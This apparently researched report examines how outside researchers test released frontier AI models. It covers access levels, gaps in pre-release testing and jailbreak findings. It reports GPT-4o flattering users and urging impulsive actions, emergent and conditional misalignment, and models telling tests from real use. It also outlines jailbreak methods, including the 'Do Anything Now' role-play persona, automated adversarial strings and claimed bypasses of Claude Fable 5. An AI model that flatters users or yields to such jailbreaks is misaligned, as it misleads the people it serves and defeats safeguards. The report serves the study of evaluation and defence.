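# Testing of released frontier AI models by unaffiliated researchers: what it has found and what it cannot see

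## Who tests released models, and what access they have

A company normally tests a new AI model before releasing it, and may let a few outside groups test it too. After release, anyone can test it. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and hobbyists sign up for the product, paying if they have to, and look for faults. Some try to get round the model's safeguards or make it reveal its training data. Others measure how well it does on hard tasks, or pose as distressed teenagers and record its answers. These testers have no arrangement with the company and get the same access as any other customer.

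Most of this attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as summarising a contract, writing software or describing a photograph. The cutoff for the frontier is a matter of convention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They say that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use, and they call such assessments valuable but insufficient. Several of them work for organisations that do the deeper testing they recommend, so they may have an interest in that conclusion.

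### From training run to product

The developer first pre-trains a frontier model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little ability to behave appropriately in a conversation. In post-training, the developer trains it further on selected examples and rewards good answers while penalising bad ones. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

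During training, the developer saves many copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, and releases few of them. Outsiders who test a model before launch may therefore have a different checkpoint from the one that is released. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change a good deal during a month of testing. Developers also keep versions they never intend to sell. One kind is the helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing and so gives a much better idea of what the model could do if misused.

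A model only turns inputs into outputs, so a company builds a product around it to sell. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. The company also adds a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message that tells the model what role to play and what rules to follow. Users normally do not see it. The company also adds safeguards, meaning anything that keeps the model from giving harmful help. Refusal training is built into the model. Other safeguards operate outside it, such as account checks, monitoring, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

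When a chatbot declines a question about chemistry, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may be unable to answer, or it may be able to answer but trained to refuse. A line in the system prompt may forbid the topic. Or a classifier may have blocked the question before it reached the model. These cases can look much the same to an outside tester.

Customers can use a model through a chat product or an API. The chat product is a website or app where people type messages, and the company chooses the system prompt, the tools and often which of its models is used. The API is a programming interface that lets paying customers send requests from their own software. They write the system prompt, can send the same question a thousand times overnight, and can often pick a snapshot, a dated version that stays fixed, so the API is better for measurement. But most people never use it,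 and results from one route may not hold for the other. A reporter who gets alarming advice from a chat app has tested the model together with a system prompt and filters, and the same question sent through the API may get a different answer. Other companies also build products on the API, so a shop's customer-service bot may run on a frontier model with a system prompt that the model's developer didn't write.

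### Cooperative and unaffiliated testing

In pre-release cooperative testing, a developer lets outside groups or government institutes test a model before launch. Four organisations are often involved. METR, an American nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do on a computer and whether their developers could lose control of them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deceptive behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests for dangerous capabilities and misuse. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

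Cooperating with developers gives these groups access that no customer can buy. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on models still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

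Testers that cooperate with laboratories get access in return for discretion, so they can know things they are not free to say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its rules for staff. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating the model may see its outputs. They may comment on a laboratory using only public information, and should avoid blanket statements, such as that no laboratory has anything close to a given capability. They should not even confirm that METR lacks access to something, because that reveals information by exclusion. These rules are reasonable for an organisation that several competitors have to trust.

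Developers also help determine what outsiders test. According to Brundage and colleagues, access to non-public material usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's evaluations or claims, add methodological independence and supplement its expertise, "where appropriate". In that arrangement, the company's assessment comes first and outsiders check or extend it. Unaffiliated testers, by contrast, are free to study questions that the company did not think of or would have preferred to avoid.

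Testers can also lose cooperative access. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. A fuller explanation emerged about two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute could not require access because British testing is voluntary for the laboratories. By 12 October Washington had reversed the request, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister said that pre-release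 access would continue, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. As of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The public may therefore not learn what CAISI finds when it tests a model before launch.

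Unaffiliated researchers need none of these permissions. They can start testing on release day and continue for as long as the model is on sale. But by then the model is already in use, so any harm it can do may have begun. They also have only the access of an ordinary customer, who can reach little of the model.

### Levels and aspects of access

Researchers commonly sort access to a model into three depths, and Charnock and colleagues spell out what belongs to each.

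Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort and skill that go into bringing out a model's best performance. A model may do poorly on a test only because the elicitation was poor.

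Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's inner workings. The tester might see log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each possible next word or piece of a word), read the safety classifiers' verdicts, or fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. Log-probabilities make rare outputs easier to detect. Suppose a model begins its reply with a particular dangerous word once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can read only outputs needs about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the word at least once. If the tester can also see the word's log-probability, about −9.2, a single request is enough to show how likely the word is.

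White-box access is full access, which lets a tester inspect and alter the model's internal states, train it towards any objective, and analyze the classifiers separately. Charnock and colleagues know of no case in which outside evaluators have had white-box access to a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware has white-box access to the model.

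These depths of access describe what an interface offers, regardless of who uses it. Public APIs have at times offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities to ordinary customers, and unaffiliated researchers used those features to make some of their most striking findings.

Besides depth, this scheme includes two other aspects of access, information and time. Information is what the tester learns about the training data, the system prompt and tools, the company's own test results, and the safeguards. Customers have only what the developer chooses to publish, mainly in the system card, its report on a model's testing and risks. As for time, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Customers have more time than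 invited experts because they can keep testing a model until the company retires it. Charnock and colleagues argue that more of one aspect cannot make up for a lack of another: some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, however much the tester knows about the training data.

The paper builds three access levels from these aspects. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Even AL1 includes much more than a customer gets, such as checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought, a switch to turn the classifiers off, and 20 business days before launch. People who can test only the commercial model fall below AL1, in a category labeled "no external access before deployment". The paper concludes that they cannot evaluate a model reliably, because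 safeguards can obscure the upper limit of its abilities and caps on requests may leave too little data for a statistically sound result.

That verdict seems right for dangerous capabilities, where the question is what a model could do at its worst without safeguards. It applies less well to other questions. If the question is whether the chatbot that teenagers use gives them bad advice, the right thing to test is the commercial product, with its prompt and filters in place, rather than a helpful-only checkpoint.

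### What makes a tester unaffiliated

Three separate tests decide whether someone is unaffiliated:

- No agreement. The tester has no contract, confidentiality promise or programme rules in common with the developer, apart from the standard terms that every customer accepts.
- No privileged access. The tester uses only versions, interfaces and usage limits open to any paying customer. A model that a company offers to a chosen list of organisations fails this test, even if they pay for it.
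- No financial tie. The tester takes no fees, investment, share of sales or free credits from the developer, and holds no stake in it.

The conditions on agreements, access and funding are separate because each guards against a different problem. An agreement with the developer can limit what a tester publishes. Findings made with privileged access don't show what the public could have found. A tester who takes the developer's money has a reason to be lenient.

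METR fails the agreement test because it has worked with developers under agreed terms, and the access test because it has used models that customers could not get. It comes close to passing the money test. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the models. If METR ran a study through an ordinary paid account, that study would pass the access test, but METR would still have its agreements. Access therefore depends on the particular study, while agreements and money apply to the whole organisation.

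Harder cases turn up constantly in the record of post-release testing.

| Case | No agreement | No privileged access | No financial tie | Unaffiliated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of a rival laboratory who publish an attack | Pass | Pass | Pass, with a competing interest | Yes |
| Cloud company that invests in the developer and sells its model | Fail | Depends on the study | Fail | No |
| Benchmark maker that the developer pays | Fail | Depends on the study | Fail | No |
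| Bug-bounty participant | Fail | Pass if the target is the public product | Fail if a reward is paid | No |
| Security firm with laboratory contracts, publishing its own tests | Fail | Pass if it uses the public API | Fail | No |

Employees of rival developers are the only group that meets every criterion, so this report counts them as unaffiliated and names their employer. The best-known example is the Google researchers who published attacks on OpenAI's models. Rival employees have the clearest motive to embarrass the developer, but that bias gives them no reason to go easy on it. The Google researchers used the same access as any customer, so others could try to repeat their work while that version of the model was still on sale.

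The other four are affiliated, but their findings should be kept. A result that an affiliated tester got with a customer's access is still good evidence about whether public access is enough to discover a given flaw, because that depends only on the access test. It is weaker evidence of independent scrutiny, and any report of it has to state the tie. This applies to the report on Claude Fable 5's safeguards by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. It also applies to the public tracker of AI agents' behaviour run by the security firm Gray Swan.

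When a benchmark maker is paid, it also matters whether the developer has seen the questions. If it has, a high score may partly reflect preparation, and running the test carefully won't correct for that.

In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report flaws. Some bounties cover the public product, so a successful attack shows what a customer could do. When a company instead invites people to attack a safeguard before launch, they are doing pre-release cooperative testing and are paid by results.

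## What it means for pre-release testing to have missed something

When someone finds a fault in a model after its release, it is tempting to conclude that the company's testers missed it. Often nobody outside the company can know that. The testers may never have looked for the fault, or they may have reported it and lost the argument over whether to release. The question comes up for almost every post-release finding, from o3's skill at locating photographs to the jailbreaks that followed the red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers) of Claude Fable 5. There are five possible explanations:

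1. Nobody tested for the behaviour.
2. Testers looked for it but did not bring it out.
3. Testers found it, and the company released the model anyway.
4. Testers found it, and the company did not publish the result.
5. The behaviour did not exist until the company changed something after release.

Testing fell short only if nobody looked for the behaviour, or if testers looked but failed to trigger it. A company that never tested for flattery, for example, needs a new test. If testers tried to elicit flattery and failed, they need better methods or more time, and outside experts with early access might help. More testing would not fix a fault that managers already knew about. More than one explanation can apply, since a company may find a fault and release the model anyway without disclosing the result.

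### Evidence that separates the explanations

A change to the model after launch is the easiest explanation to check. If the company still offers the launch snapshot through its API, a tester can send it the same prompts. If the fault appears, it existed at launch. Otherwise an update may have introduced it, though a rare behaviour can also fail to appear by chance. Chat products seldom allow this check, and companies also retire models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were due to be removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, with no change to the API at that time.

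A snapshot fixes the model's parameters, but a fault can come from the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a run of poor answers from Claude models in August and September 2025 to three bugs in such systems. The earliest began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Sonnet 4 had been available since May, so no test at launch could have caught the bug.

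Updates go through tests of their own, so the question of what testers missed comes up again for each one. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, and they need different explanations:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and it went ahead.
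- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning once a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' everyday use.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Staff had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no drop in quality. A broader set of tests later included one that showed a 3 per cent drop.

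So the company knew the downside of the first change, but its tests did not reveal the harm from the other two. Users could not have worked this out because each change affected different people at different times, and together they looked like one vague decline.

A system card can show that the developer knew of a weakness before release. In the card for its o3 model, released in April 2025, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 33 per cent on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. Anyone who later found o3 inventing facts about a person had rediscovered a weakness that OpenAI had already measured, published and accepted.

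If a card leaves a behaviour out, readers can't tell whether nobody tested for it, the tests found nothing or the company withheld the result. Anthropic, for example, removed passages from the public version of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* because it expected publishing them to increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR and an internal review team saw the full text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on the cuts. This is better than omitting text silently, but the public still can't check whether any of the removed passages described a fault.

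A developer's own review after something goes wrong is usually the most informative evidence, because its staff know what they tested and when. But the company also has reasons to describe its mistake kindly, so a second account from employees is valuable, and both exist for GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept updating the version in ChatGPT. It rolled out one update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users complained almost at once that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. It told one user, who had jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. The technical term for this behaviour is sycophancy, which includes agreeing with people as well as praising them. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

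Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Its first review, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the same week and blamed too much weight on short-term feedback from users. A longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and went through the tests that came before the launch:

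| Test | What it showed before launch |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, personality and so on) | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test (some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions) | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
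| Tests of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But updates did not have to pass a test for sycophancy. A few testers were uneasy about this update, but its numbers were good, and managers decided to launch it. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

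The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it judged the update by user ratings and preferences much like the feedback used to train it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People often like flattery, so both the new reward and the test could favor it.

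The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI chose. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both statements could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal sessions. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had a much more specific warning than a feeling that something was off.

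By OpenAI's own account, pre-release testing only partly missed the sycophancy. The formal tests missed it because none of them measured it, but some staff noticed at least part of it, and the company released the update anyway. OpenAI could have measured the problem, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, but on 24 April it had no such measurement to weigh against the A/B results.

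It is harder to tell when the sycophancy began than the quick withdrawal suggests. OpenAI restored its late-March version, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Since March, he had also been getting puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The outcry was therefore a response to a sharp increase in sycophancy, and a milder form remained in the product after the rollback.

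OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. It published its first sycophancy results with GPT-5 that August. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had a section on simulated mental-health conversations.

### GPT-4.1, released without a safety report

On 14 April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API and published no safety report. OpenAI said the model was not a frontier model, but it probably was one by the one-year cutoff that Brundage and colleagues use.

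Outsiders filled the gap within days. SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, built a financial adviser chatbot with long instructions on what to refuse and some planted passwords to protect. It ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks and awkward requests against the chatbot, which ran first on GPT-4o and then on GPT-4.1. SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) says in its summary that GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o with the same instructions, and three times as many after SplxAI edited the instructions along the lines OpenAI recommends. (The body of the report gives three times for the unedited instructions too.) GPT-4.1 did much better with instructions written from scratch for it.

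These results should be discounted somewhat because SplxAI had a product to sell, tested only one chatbot, and keeps the full list of scenarios secret, so nobody can repeat the work. It also wrote the original instructions for GPT-4o, which gave the older model an advantage. SplxAI responds that many businesses will likewise move their old instructions to the new model. One of its data scientists said in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* that writing effective new instructions took the team four or five hours.

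A second warning came from Owain Evans, whose group had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In a talk called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) later confirmed that GPT-4.1 becomes less aligned after such training. Unlike SplxAI's evidence, these findings concern a model that a customer has altered.

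The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's testing missed these problems. SplxAI published eight days after the launch, so a later update is unlikely to have caused them. OpenAI may not have tested for such misuse, may have tested and found little, or may have known about the problems and said nothing. When CyberScoop asked, a spokesperson pointed to policies that give priority to severe harms and to models more powerful than any already available. Those policies make light testing plausible but don't prove it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said people could reasonably disagree about whether models like this one need testing, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment.

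OpenAI opened a web page for safety results in May, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. In August, OpenAI (2025) reported results for GPT-4.1 from a joint exercise in which it and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic's half of the exercise found that GPT-4.1 would cooperate with some misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. These later results are evidence about the model, but they don't show what OpenAI knew on the day of release.

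### Why many users find what a few testers do not

GPT-4o's flattery was common enough that people noticed it within hours. Many other faults are rare, and then the number of tries matters a great deal. Suppose a behaviour appears with frequency p each time someone sends a request. The chance that it stays away is 1 − p for one request and (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent requests. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

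1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Frequency of the behaviour | 1,000 tries | 30,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |

If a rare behaviour occurs with probability p on each try, testers need about 3/p tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. By the same arithmetic, if a team makes 1,000 tries and sees nothing, the true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

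*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while released models answer billions a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each had sent only one message, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would have appeared about 50,000 times in a week.

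A small team can make up for some of this by measuring more carefully. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. They do this by repeated sampling or, with less computation, from the model's log-probabilities. Even prompts that the model nearly always refuses have a small chance of working. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used tests of 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time.

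The method requires test prompts that resemble the ones real users will send, and with only ten data points, its results depend heavily on chance. The testers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method would not have helped a company that had no test for sycophancy.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but test prompts often resemble one another. Suppose that one question in 10,000 always triggers a fault and the others never do. A team that asks a thousand unrelated questions has a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the team instead rewords ten questions a hundred times each, and the rewording makes no difference, it has in effect asked only ten questions, and its chance is about 0.1 per cent.

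Requests from the same user aren't independent of each other. A fault that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. At that rate, a thousand independent requests would almost certainly have included a misrouted one. But once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports conflicted.

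Running more tests also doesn't help if they all leave out the condition that triggers the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless examples. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, looked aligned in standard tests whatever the mixture. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, it gave misaligned answers, and did so more often if it had trained on more insecure code. They found a consistent pattern in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For such a model, p may be close to zero in the test and much higher in a programmer's daily work. Bengio and colleagues warn of a related problem, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Claude Code's idle-session bug didn't depend on this ability, but a tester who never left a session alone for an hour could still have run any number of tests without encountering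 it.

Finally, somebody has to recognise the behaviour and report it. Users in OpenAI's A/B test saw the flattery and liked it. Anthropic received complaints from early August 2025 but couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

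Complaints also don't tell us how many conversations went well. A thousand screenshots can prove that a model flatters people, but they can't show whether it does so in one conversation in ten or one in 10,000. To estimate the rate, someone has to send a known number of varied prompts to a fixed version of the model and count the flattering replies.

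## Jailbreaks found after release, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It usually takes some effort, unlike GPT-4o's flattery, which users got without asking for it. Hobbyists often announce a jailbreak within hours of a model's launch, with a few screenshots that rarely show how serious it is.

A jailbreak only gives someone access to a capability, which is what the model could do without safeguards. If a model can't design a working virus, no prompt will get one out of it, even if it agrees to try. Someone who gets past a false refusal also gets round a safeguard, but this differs from a jailbreak because the company was happy to provide the answer. For example, a nurse might ask what dose of a drug is dangerous, be blocked by a classifier, and then get an answer by rewording the question.

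The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines it as any prompt, script or harness (the software that runs a model) that lets a user work as if the safeguards did not exist. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe that consistently produces accurate and harmful information, rather than a single toxic reply. Most serious harm takes many steps, so someone planning a cyberattack, for example, needs help that keeps working, including on questions they haven't thought of yet.

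### From role-play to automated attacks

Attackers have a few basic approaches. They can put a forbidden request inside a story or a role, disguise it in another language or a code, or split it into pieces that each look harmless. They can keep arguing after a refusal. They can also have a program try thousands of variations and build on the ones that get furthest. (Customers who can fine-tune a model have another way in, by training the refusals out of it.)

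The first well-known jailbreaks of ChatGPT used role-play. Within weeks of the chatbot's release on 30 November 2022, users were sharing prompts that told it to play a character with no rules. The best-known character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". OpenAI repeatedly adjusted the model, and users responded with new versions of the prompt. Writing these prompts took no technical skill. The results were usually more embarrassing than dangerous, partly because models at the time could give little help with anything dangerous.

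In July 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that a program could find attacks automatically. The program searched for strings of characters, mostly gibberish to a human reader, that made a model much less likely to refuse. The search needed the model's parameters, so the researchers ran it on small open-weight models. The same strings also worked on closed models, whose parameters the researchers could not see. They succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 per cent against Google's PaLM 2, and 2 per cent against Anthropic's Claude 2.

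OpenAI's testers could not have tried those strings before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, because Zou's group had not yet found them. But OpenAI knew of the general weakness and said at launch that jailbreaks could still get around the model's refusals. A researcher interviewed for CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* in September 2026 described jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open-weight models to frontier systems. The interview also covered training AI attackers with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each successful attack.

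In 2023 the main defence was refusal training, which a clever prompt could target directly. Developers have since put more of the defence outside the model. For Fable 5, Anthropic runs classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag, and the user gets a notice. An attacker who persuades Fable 5 to cooperate therefore still has to get past the classifiers. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks that run across many requests.

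These defences make attacks more expensive but not impossible. Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading laboratories, reports that it broke every frontier model it tried, though the work had become much harder. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does pre-release testing for many developers, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and it estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000 for either model, compared with less than $300 for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A criminal gang could easily afford $14,000, but the true cost may be higher.

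Some safeguards hardly work. In May 2026 FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area, from chemical weapons to terrorism. A published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model also worked unchanged. Either DeepSeek didn't try this public attack before release, or it knew the attack worked and released the model anyway.

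Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures. In its chemical-weapons test, one attempt had a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance with Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give about a 50 per cent chance of at least one break with Astra and 95 per cent with Neon, though one break is still far from a universal jailbreak.

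Companies have also automated attacks on their own models. Anthropic set out to build a system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and only on biological weapons, so it isn't clear that the system would do as well on other subjects, such as cyberattacks.

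### Announced jailbreaks and confirmed ones

A hobbyist who goes by Pliny the Liberator is known for announcing jailbreaks of new models. Shortly after Fable 5's June 2026 release, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny offered screenshots as evidence and also released what was allegedly the model's system prompt.

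Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not got past the classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. (They may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request.) The rest, it said, contained general information from public sources.

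Pliny and Anthropic may be describing the same event but using "jailbreak" differently. Refusal training is a safeguard, so getting a model past its refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic reserves the word for attacks that defeat its core safeguards and give real help with something very dangerous. Pliny probably got past the refusals but has not shown a way past the classifiers. However, Anthropic's rebuttal relies on usage records that outsiders can't check. The system prompt matters least, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

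Others repeated the jailbreak claim without these qualifications. The well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days, which is more than Pliny's screenshots establish.

Pliny made further claims in July, including one about a "universal" technique, but withheld the details. The technique remains unconfirmed because others can't test it. FAR.AI failed to find a cheap universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that month, but this doesn't disprove the claim, since Pliny might know a technique that FAR.AI doesn't.

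| Finding | Evidence made public | Who else checked it | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny's jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | Screenshots | Anthropic, which disputes it | At most, a way past the model's own refusals |
| Pliny's "universal" technique, July 2026 | None | Nobody in public | Nothing yet |
| FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026 | Success rates by subject | Anyone with API access can try the published attack | Safeguards that fail almost every time |
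| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, June 2026 | Descriptions by people who read the report | Anthropic and an outside expert | A real bypass of disputed severity |

### The tests before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for selected organisations. The company considered the model better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so a general release depended on the safeguards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

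In the preceding weeks, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A bug bounty accounted for more than 1,000 of those hours and produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This test used only single messages, whereas real attackers can hold long conversations.

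The one warning came from the British institute, which had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch post and released the model anyway. It argued that probably nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its monitoring to catch.

Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this range of requests the safety margin. An attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary is still in the margin and has gained little. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model, and many users complained that the model was too restrictive.

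### Amazon's report and the shutdown

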